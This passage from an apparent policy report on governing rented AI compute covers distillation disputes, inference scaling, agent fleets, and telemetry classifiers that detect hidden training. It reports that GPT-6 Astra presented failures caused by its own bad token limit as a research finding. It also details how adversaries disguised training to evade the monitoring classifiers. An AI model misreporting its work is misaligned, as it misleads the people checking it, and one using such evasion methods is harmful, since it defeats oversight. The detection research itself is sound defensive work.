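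Detailed replies from the accused companies are hard to find. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report on the June letter. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to kick away the ladder. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Its defense of distillation answers only part of the accusation, because Anthropic accepts that the technique is legitimate and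 says AI companies routinely use it internally. Anthropic objects to false accounts and copying without permission.

In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to a lack of evidence, and some emphasised the technical innovations in Moonshot's model. The Interconnected blog essay *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that not every Chinese developer needs distillation, and that cutting it off would be a temporary setback, worse for independent start-ups than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

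The amount of data suggests that the answer varies by company. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's first campaign comes to 300 million tokens, a small fraction of what anyone can download in OpenThoughts 3. So little text is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, although a few hundred million tokens of good grading might help more than one would expect from the amount. MiniMax's 26 billion tokens and Alibaba's 300 billion are substantial even by post-training standards.

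Properly measuring the effect of Claude's answers would require training the same model twice, once with them and once without. *The Distillation Game* does this for a tiny student model. For Kimi or Qwen, only the developers could do it, and they have no reason to publish the result.

### A capability rule, a contract matter or a larger training total

One view is that distillation needs its own capability rule, because it transfers a model's abilities and compute rules don't cover it. American politicians have moved partway toward this. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Congress had not done by mid-November. It also calls for the government to put the developers involved on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. A milder bipartisan bill would produce federal guidance on countering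 distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The House chairmen recommend imposing costs on illicit extraction. As of October, the government had not listed any developer for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

These are measures by one country against companies in another. A treaty would need a definition that both sides could apply to their own companies, and the current ones don't suit that purpose well. Hansen describes distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which leaves out a developer that buys answers under its own name. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation likewise requires the campaign to be covert and unauthorised. If an American provider sold a foreign developer the right to train on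 a billion answers, neither definition would apply, although the student model would learn just as much. If the treaty is about capability, it has to cover authorised sales as well.

The opposing view is that this use is a matter of contract and states have no reason to negotiate about it, because providers already forbid it in their terms, can close accounts and can sue. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others took a similar position in an open letter in July, arguing that distillation is an essential way to improve and test models and that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with unlawful extraction. Constantin (2026) counted 25 original signatories in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Nathan Lambert,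 who researches post-training, objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard technique together with deception and broken terms of service. He also warns that this confusion is shaping bills in Congress, according to a summary of *The Distillation Panic* by bayesiansapien (2026).

Contracts are a weak remedy across borders. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A contract also protects only the provider's interests. If a provider willingly sells access to a rival state's developers, nobody has broken any terms, but the provider's government may still object.

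A developer could count the teacher model's FLOP toward the student model's training total, much as European law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. This fits the existing thresholds and closes a gap in compute accounting, but the added compute would be small. The February campaigns used 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Adding even 10% to V3's total would take more than two billion exchanges of the same length.

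Counting a share of the teacher's training compute would produce a larger number, but there is no sensible way to divide that compute among a provider's thousands of customers. Bought transcripts add another difficulty, because the teacher originally produced them for somebody else.

It makes sense to leave API distillation out of a duty to notify compute, because compute notices would reveal almost nothing about it, however much the student model learned. The contract view reaches the same result for a different reason. States that want to limit what models learn through API distillation need a separate rule about models and their outputs.

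Even a separate rule could not rely on routine notices from providers. Anthropic didn't know at first that it was serving the companies it later named, and most of the accounts in one Moonshot network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A provider could report a campaign after discovering it, as Anthropic did. But such a report to another government would accuse its companies of fraud, unlike a routine notice about a data-centre lease. Parties that wanted both kinds of report would probably do better to keep them separate, so that a dispute over an alleged theft didn't also stop the exchange of figures on rented chips.

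### Synthetic data from an open-weight model

A customer can also produce training data without buying access to anyone's model, by renting raw computing capacity and using an open-weight model to generate the answers. Running a model with 37 billion active parameters, the reference cluster could generate the central example's 32 billion tokens in about nine hours, or a trillion tokens in 11 days.

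With an open-weight teacher, the chips do the same work as in API distillation, but the host supplies only compute, since the customer could download the model for free. A notice giving the number of chips and the length of the lease therefore describes this transfer quite well. In API distillation, the compute is cheap and the valuable part is the provider's model, which the customer could not otherwise use.

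A treaty that counts the answers generated during reinforcement learning as training should also count answers generated through an API to train another model. It would again depend on the customer to declare this use.

Because the customer holds the teacher's weights, it can also record the probability of every possible next token. This makes the original 2015 technique, a better form of distillation, available again. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. As open models improve, developers have less need for Claude or GPT as teachers, so a rule limited to APIs would cover a shrinking share of distillation.

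This kind of distillation is often lawful. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, gives the example of Thinking Machines, which pretrained its Inkling model independently and then fine-tuned it partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Using answers from GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken their providers' terms. But according to the US agencies, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If they are right, anyone applying a rule that traced capability through training data would have to decide whether Inkling had inherited any from GPT-4o, and how many models back to look.

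## Judging agents and long reasoning on rented chips

A customer can get much more out of a finished model by using more computation, without changing any weights. The customer can have the model reason for longer or attempt a problem repeatedly, and can also run many agents in parallel. Each agent is a model in a loop with tools that works through a long task with little human input. All of this is inference, so a duty limited to training would not cover it, however much the customer gained.

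### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The extra tokens let it try an approach, detect a mistake and start again.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. In practice the gain from repeated attempts is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. The customer also has to find the right answer among the 500, which is easy only if a program can test them.

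The fullest account of what this means for governance is *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by Toby Ord of Oxford University. It cites a 2023 Epoch AI estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference.

That estimate predates today's reasoning models, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Later evidence mainly shows that developers have extended the range of compute that models can use at inference. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. *Beyond Training* suggests that heavy inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training, but this is an illustration, not a measurement.

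The table applies the 2023 exchange rate to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which the reference cluster could pretrain in 39 days. The assumptions are 37 billion active parameters, 10,000 tokens per ordinary answer, and a cluster output of 88 billion tokens a day.

| Inference per question | Equivalent training compute, low estimate | High estimate | Questions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 8.8 million |
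| 10 times | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 880,000 |
| 100 times | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 88,000 |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 8,800 |
| 10,000 times | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10^28 | 880 |

The last row uses Ord's example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. The reference cluster would need over a century to train the larger model. If the example holds, the cluster could still answer 880 questions a day at the same quality using the smaller model. That is too few for a chatbot company, but it might be useful to a weapons laboratory or a team looking for flaws in a rival's software.

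The last row is also the least reliable, since it applies the exchange rate at a scale where gains often stop. Each question would use 100 million tokens. Systems sometimes produce nearly that much text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described one that wrote as much as the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica. But according to Ord, extra inference helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time.

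Ord argues that training thresholds become a poorer guide to what a model can do, and that stolen or downloaded weights are worth less to anyone who wants to use them at scale, because running them well is expensive. If each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. Because inference can run in many smaller data centres, Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to work less well.

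If a model performs well only with a lot of inference, a customer who has the weights still needs chips every time they use the model. This makes rented inference more important to count in a rental treaty, even if it is harder to detect.

Ord (2025) doesn't recommend dropping training thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training, and they benefit from extra inference too. In the February version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord expected rapid scaling of inference to "derail" governance by training thresholds, but softened this to "potentially undermine" in the October version.

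### Converting chips into workers

The reference cluster handles about a million tokens per second, enough for 20,000 streams of text at 50 tokens per second each. Comparing these streams to 20,000 workers is misleading, even though each one produces more than 30 words per second, far faster than any person writes.

The million tokens include those the model reads. An agent working on software might read nine tokens of code and test results for every one it writes. If reading a token took as much compute as writing one, the cluster could keep only 2,000 agents writing at full speed. Reading takes less, so the true number is higher.

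Memory also limits how many agents the cluster can run at once. While an agent works, the chips store intermediate results for every token in its context, to avoid computing them again. If that takes 100 kilobytes per token and each agent has 100,000 tokens in its context, each agent needs 10 gigabytes, and 20,000 agents need 200 terabytes. The cluster has about 60 terabytes, and copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one for every 16 chips, would take up half of that. The rest has room for about 2,900 agents. Operators can move some of the stored results to slower memory, but this slows the agents down.

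If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. Good agents catch many of their own errors, but this uses extra tokens.

Agents wait for tests to run, websites to respond and people to answer questions. The chips can serve other agents in the meantime, so waiting slows each agent more than it reduces the cluster's total output. The waiting agents still take up memory.

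If each task uses 5 million tokens from start to finish, the cluster could attempt 17,600 tasks a day. If a person spent half an hour checking each result, the customer would need 1,100 full-time reviewers. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and agents do everything else instantly, the project goes only ten times faster.

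A fleet of agents is most like a workforce on tasks whose results are easy to check. A program can confirm that code passes its tests or that an attack on a computer works, but not that an intelligence assessment is sound. A treaty body therefore can't determine how much labour a customer has received by counting streams or tokens. The count gives an upper limit on the activity, but the value of that activity depends on the model, the task and the customer's own staff.

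### How much AI research agents do

AI research may be the work that matters most for a treaty on AI compute. If agents can speed up that research, a customer that rents chips only for inference could still be getting help developing its next model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put figures on the role of Claude in the company's own research and development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), sets out the method:

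1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

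Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. This is the level just below full autonomy, which no task reached. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

The obvious weakness is that Anthropic, which sells Claude, used Claude to grade itself. The jump since February may also overstate the change, because a modest improvement can move many tasks up a level at once. If the tasks Claude leads are routine, its quarter of the work may account for less than a quarter of the progress. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check figures like these.

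One such group, METR, which evaluates AI systems, has already looked at the effect on progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

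METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If both figures are right, AI help adds about 0.8 times the company's earlier pace. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

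Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

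In research, choosing what to try next is harder than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment on this skill. At difficult points in real projects, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Models look much less capable in Epoch AI's tests on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

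A junior researcher might have made some of these mistakes, and a supervisor would have had to catch them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had to drop a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

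Newer models did not change the overall result. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's employee standard.

The Anthropic and Epoch results conflict less than they appear to. Work that Claude "leads" still has a human supervisor, who may correct it, whereas Epoch asked whether it could accept the work as it stood. Much AI research also consists of code that a computer can test, while many of Epoch's tasks call for taste and judgement. Together, the evidence supports treating agents as valuable assistance to an organisation that already has good researchers, but not counting each agent as a researcher.

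AI progress also doesn't increase in proportion to labour. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double. Anthropic had implied a figure of around 40 times. A rented fleet adds workers rather than making each one faster, and this probably helps even less because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

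Those experiments also need chips. A customer with a rented fleet and no other computing power could produce thousands of research ideas but test few of them. The fleet is most useful to a developer that already has a training cluster at home. Agents abroad could write the code and study the results while the home cluster ran the experiments, with only text crossing the border. The foreign host would see ordinary inference, and even a tight limit on network speed would not prevent this.

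### The same fleet through an API and on raw capacity

A foreign developer could run this fleet through a provider's API or rent the reference cluster and load an open-weight model onto it. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). At a million tokens per second, nine-tenths of them read, the API would cost about $970,000 a day before any discounts, while the cluster costs about $36,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. The API customer gets a stronger model, but the provider would notice an account that large.

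The API provider knows a great deal about this customer. *Beyond Training* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all count the tokens in each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. Providers can also cap a customer's rate of use. But the records may not last. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply to have it keep none. A treaty that relied on API logs would have to set a minimum retention period.

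Anthropic's monitoring of agents on its own systems gives some idea of what watching large numbers of agents involves. In August, an automated monitor reviewed over a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people looked at roughly the 50 most urgent. A provider could monitor 20,000 foreign agents in the same way, with machines doing nearly all the work. But monitoring for dangerous actions could miss an agent doing competent AI research for a rival state, because that research need not involve any.

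When a customer rents raw capacity and runs its own model, the host loses nearly all of this, and the customer can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Most of the controls in *Beyond Training* assume that the party deploying the model cooperates, but here that party is the customer the controls are supposed to check.

A chip provider or an API provider can stop all of a customer's agents at once, but the customer can keep the agents' code, notes and unfinished work if it has stored copies elsewhere. A customer renting chips to run an open-weight model can restart on any other provider's chips, while an API customer has to find another model that does the job as well and adapt its agents to it.

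### Whether training will remain a usable boundary

Some researchers think the line between training and inference is becoming less useful for regulation. *Beyond Training* calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Its reasons are that inference is using more compute, tools and memory can turn a modest model into a strong agent, and compression lets capable models run on consumer hardware. It adds that the training thresholds in the EU, the UK and the revoked US order do not address inference.

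That last point is slightly overstated, since the EU counts inference that generates training data. It also became outdated two months later, when the American rule of November 2026 introduced a limit on chip speed that covers both inference and training. *Beyond Training* would keep training thresholds as a first screen for powerful models and add controls on inference.

Those controls probably could not replace a training boundary in a treaty. Of the 20 mechanisms the taxonomy rates, 15 already have commercial building blocks in use. But the rating covers only the building blocks, and none of the mechanisms is adequate against a state-level deployer, the adversary a treaty has to consider. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

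Ansari's companion study of hardware doesn't offer an easy replacement either. Billing records are available now, and they show chip-hours regardless of what the chips are doing. Counters built into chips could measure FLOP directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. A simple counter would record only a total. These tools suit a rule about capacity, and they would work just as well if the difference between training and inference disappeared.

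Inspectors with access to the machines could still distinguish inference from training by checking whether a model's weights had changed. But the assumption that a customer gains little unless the weights change has weakened. A fleet of agents can build up notes, tools and tested code over months, and the customer keeps all of it even though the weights stay the same.

Developers can also use inference to improve a model's weights. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games of Go against itself, using a lengthy search to choose each move. The developers then trained the model to predict the search's choices directly, and repeated the cycle. The final model had a rating of 5,185 with the search. Without it, the rating was 3,055, close to that of the best human players. Ord says it is unclear whether the method would work for language models, and as of October 2025 he had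 not seen a developer succeed with it. If it did work, a project would alternate between inference and training many times, and a rule that counted only the training would leave out much of the computation used to produce the model.

Agents that do AI research would mix training and inference even more closely. An agent looking for a better training method will fine-tune small models to test its ideas, and each test might use a few chips for an hour. Thousands of agents could start hundreds of these jobs a day on the same rented cluster. The customer's own staff might not know how many of its chips were training at any moment, so the customer could not in good faith comply with a duty to declare every change of use.

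## Finding out what providers can tell apart

A provider has its own evidence of what a customer's chips are doing, even if the customer can't say. How much evidence it has depends on how the customer rents the chips.

| What the provider can examine | Raw capacity | Managed fine-tuning | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and bill | Chips, hours and a ceiling on FLOP | Base model and size of the job | Tokens read and written |
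| Number and linking of chips | Whether the chips could train one large model together | Little, as customers may share chips | Little, as customers usually share chips |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together, and in what rhythm | Little that the job record lacks | Size and timing of requests |
| Chip telemetry | Training or inference, with some errors | Not needed to identify the job | The load from all customers together |
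| Content | None by default | Training data and settings | Every request and output |

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that providers use such records to check their largest customers. The process has four steps:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few.
2. It runs known jobs on them and records how the machines behave.
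3. It uses the recordings to set thresholds or to build a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
4. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants one of these configurations, asks what the customer will use it for, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. Staff follow up if the classifier is unsure.

Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and inference, but the evidence was limited. The main experiment they cited reached 95% accuracy at telling ten kinds of AI model apart, which is a different task from distinguishing training from inference.

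### The contract and the layout of the chips

Billing records are the hardest evidence to falsify. A customer can give a false name, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible to alter the record of which machines it rented and for how long. A provider can also use the bill to calculate the most FLOP a customer could have used, which can rule out large training runs without any monitoring. For example, twenty H100s rented for 30 days can't complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

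A provider can't confirm from the bill that a run took place, and when it gets the billing information depends on the type of rental. Customers reserve some machines for days or months, and the provider knows the length of the lease from the start. It rents others on demand and bills by the second or hour, so it learns the total only afterwards.

The next clue is how the chips are connected. Pretraining a large model requires machines to exchange data constantly, and the provider knows which of its machines share a fast network. The 2023 US executive order on AI, rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a computing speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. The reference cluster has less than a hundredth of that computing speed, so it would not have qualified.

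If the 758 H100s sat in 95 separate machines with only ordinary internet connections between them, they could serve a chatbot but would be poorly suited to pretraining. A fast network is weaker evidence that a customer is pretraining, because the customer may need one to run a model too large for a single machine, or may get one only because all of the provider's AI machines have it.

Heim and colleagues also recommend recording the customer's computing speed as well as its total FLOP. A customer could train a model partly with one provider and then move the unfinished weights to another. Neither provider would see the total FLOP, but each would see a cluster fast enough for a large run.

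### Traffic between the chips

Large training jobs often use several copies of the model, each working on different data. At the end of every step, the copies combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of gradients is about 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Copies that only serve users have no gradients to exchange. Regular bursts of heavy traffic between machines are therefore good evidence of training, even if the provider can't read the data being sent.

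*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gets a surprising amount of information from this traffic. Researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built it to find faults that slow training. It uses records from network switches, which give the time, size, duration and endpoints of each transfer, but not the content.

The system first groups chips that exchange data with each other. Switches don't record traffic inside a machine, so it then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines. From one minute of records, it correctly identified 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips. In five jobs with 1,024 chips each, it also identified without error which connections carried gradients between copies of the model and which linked successive parts of a single copy. In another test, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within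 0.3%.

A provider with such a system could report, without asking the customer, how many chips a training job used and when it began. But the platform ran only training jobs, so the researchers never had to distinguish training from inference. They also checked the results on internal customers' jobs, because other customers' settings were private.

Fine-tuning leaves much less network traffic to detect. A small job may fit inside one machine and produce no traffic between machines. With LoRA, copies of the model need to exchange gradients only for the added weights. For the 70-billion-weight model, that might be half a gigabyte instead of 140.

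### Readings from the chips

Chip telemetry is available even when a job uses only one chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the fullest test of it. The study used nine readings, taken once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Nvidia's standard software supplies all nine without measurably slowing the job.

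The researchers collected these readings during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chips were doing.

They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. The classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. The researchers tested it on runs it had not been trained on.

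| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All windows | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Training windows | 98.9% detected |
| Other windows | 3.06% wrongly flagged as training |
| Undisguised jobs on a chip model new to the classifier | Over 99% classified correctly |
| Training disguised across several chips, with a method new to the classifier | 99.6% or more detected |
| Full fine-tuning disguised by someone who knew the classifier | 87% detected |
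| LoRA disguised by someone who knew the classifier | 43% detected |

The last two rows also concern disguises that were new to the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari attribute the good results partly to energy use. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running the model on them, because of the backward pass. They are right that disguising the workload can't remove this difference, but a provider of raw capacity doesn't know how many tokens the customer has processed, so it can't calculate the energy per token. A chip busy with inference can also draw a lot of power.

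The pattern over time seems to be more useful, because the chip's readings often repeat with each training step. The researchers also tried a simpler test on an H100, based on how many operations a job does for each byte it reads from memory. Of 286 ways of running a model without training it, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so a rule based on this ratio alone would produce many false alarms.

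The result for new chip models is encouraging for a treaty, since data centres replace their hardware every few years. But it depended on data from the eight other chip models. A classifier trained on only one consumer card often had an accuracy below 50% on data-centre chips.

### From 98% accuracy to a list of customers

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are training:

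- hits = 98.9% × 200 ≈ 198
- false alarms = 3.06% × 9,800 ≈ 300

Only about 40% of the 498 alarms would be correct. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of their runs were training. When training makes up a smaller share of a provider's jobs, a larger share of the alarms is false.

| Training jobs out of 10,000 | Hits | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
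|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 198 | 2 | 300 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 11 | 275 | 78% |
| 4,000 | 3,956 | 44 | 184 | 96% |

A provider can improve these odds by classifying only its largest rentals, where training is probably more common. If 40 of its 100 largest customers are training, a classifier with the same rates would correctly flag about 40 customers and wrongly flag about two.

Asking customers to declare their training makes the remaining alarms less reliable. Suppose 190 of the 200 training customers declare it honestly. The provider now needs the classifier only for the other 9,810 jobs, of which 10 are training. The classifier flags those 10 but still raises 300 false alarms, so about 3% of the alarms are right. Customers who don't declare their training may also disguise it, which would reduce the number of correct alarms further.

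All these calculations apply the measured rates to whole jobs, but the rates are for 30-second windows. An hour of inference contains 120 windows, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06% the classifier would wrongly flag three or four of them. If the errors were independent and the provider investigated every job with at least one alarm, it would investigate 98% of its hour-long inference jobs. If it investigated only jobs with alarms in most windows, it would almost never investigate an innocent customer.

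The errors are probably not independent, though. An inference job that resembles training at noon is likely to resemble it at one o'clock too. In the extreme case, the classifier always gets the same 3% of inference customers wrong, and the provider still has 300 false alarms however long it watches. A treaty body should ask for the error rate for whole jobs, which would settle how many false alarms to expect.

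The provider can also change the threshold for investigating a workload, because the classifier gives a probability that the workload is training. A regulator looking for secret projects could investigate everything above 20%, while a cloud company that wanted to keep its customers might wait for 95%. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high because of the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

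### How well disguises work

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on the results. The first version, trained only on ordinary jobs, missed every instance of one kind of disguised training. The final version detected an average of 95.2% of training disguised by methods it had not seen, or 92.2% if the average includes adversaries who knew how the classifier worked.

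In the final round, those adversaries could study the previous version of the classifier in detail. The improved classifier then caught between 43% and 87% of their disguises when the method was new to it, and all of them once it had been exposed to the method. This makes it hard for a treaty to rely on one agreed classifier, because publishing it would let every customer study it, while keeping it secret would require customers and other states to take its results on trust.

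LoRA was the hardest case because it changes so few weights. Under a treaty with a high FLOP threshold, small LoRA jobs are the least important to detect. Missing a long reinforcement learning job that used LoRA would matter more.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found the same weakness with different equipment. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when the chip waits for data from memory and draws less power.

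The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of disguised LoRA. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during the weight update raised the LoRA figure to at least 98%. The researchers chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms in their own undisguised recordings, so it could cause some in other recordings.

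Disguising training also slows it down. In the cases for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. If the same losses applied to the reference cluster, a pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP would take 54 to 127 days instead of 39. The customer would have to pay for a much longer lease, and the provider could see this from the bill.

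### What the experiments leave open

Both experiments were much smaller than the reference cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machine had eight chips, and the reference cluster would need 95 such machines. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip and models of at most 21 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training jobs to remain distinctive because the chips running them have to communicate so much, and the near-perfect results on several chips support this. But nobody has published a test of the method on hundreds of linked chips with real customers.

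The evidence on inference is also weak. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service answering many users at once, which is probably what most large inference customers run. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded chips processing input text but not generating any. The false-alarm rate for a busy chatbot could therefore be higher or lower than 3%, and the base-rate calculation depends heavily on that rate.

Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of training runs has no separate category for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's answers are running ordinary inference, so their telemetry may contain no sign of training.

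The classifiers also detect only whether a chip is training. A chip that generates answers for distillation behaves like one that answers any other user, and the power draw of a translation service doesn't reveal whether its customer is a publisher or an intelligence agency. The researchers did not try to identify recommender systems either, which a provider would have to do to check an exemption like the American one.

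More detailed readings could reveal more about inference. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters inside a chip to check the size of the model the chip is running. According to the project's code page (sept-usc, *Wave*), the tests include claims about a model's minimum or maximum size that are wrong by 25%. Such a check might be useful for a treaty that treated large models differently.

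Rahman and Tajdari report that reading the counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. They attribute the slowdown to the software that reads the counters, which Nvidia designed for finding faults in programs. A provider could perhaps use this method for occasional spot checks, but no customer would accept it running all the time on a working service.

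### When the provider runs the model itself

A provider of managed fine-tuning knows without a classifier that it is training a model, because it starts the job itself. On a service like Tinker, the provider can also count the customer's commands, and a repeating sequence of generation, backward pass and update is a strong sign of reinforcement learning. This makes managed fine-tuning easier to report accurately than raw capacity.

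An API provider can likewise be certain that it is performing inference, and its token counts show how much. Chip telemetry adds almost nothing, since each chip may be processing requests from dozens of customers at once. Even full access to those requests doesn't show what customers do with the answers.

When one company rents compute from another and resells it in a different form, the evidence is divided between them. For example, a firm that rents raw capacity and sells API access on it has the content of the API calls, while the data centre has the power readings and network records. The data centre could tell a treaty body that 700 chips appear to be running inference, but only the firm could say who the inference is for.

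### Checking a tenant and checking a provider

A provider that checks its tenant owns the machines, so it can trust its own bills, switches and power meters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls only its own software, not the hardware or the system that manages the machine. A tenant that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system might be able to interfere with the chip readings, so the provider would also need measurements from outside the machine.

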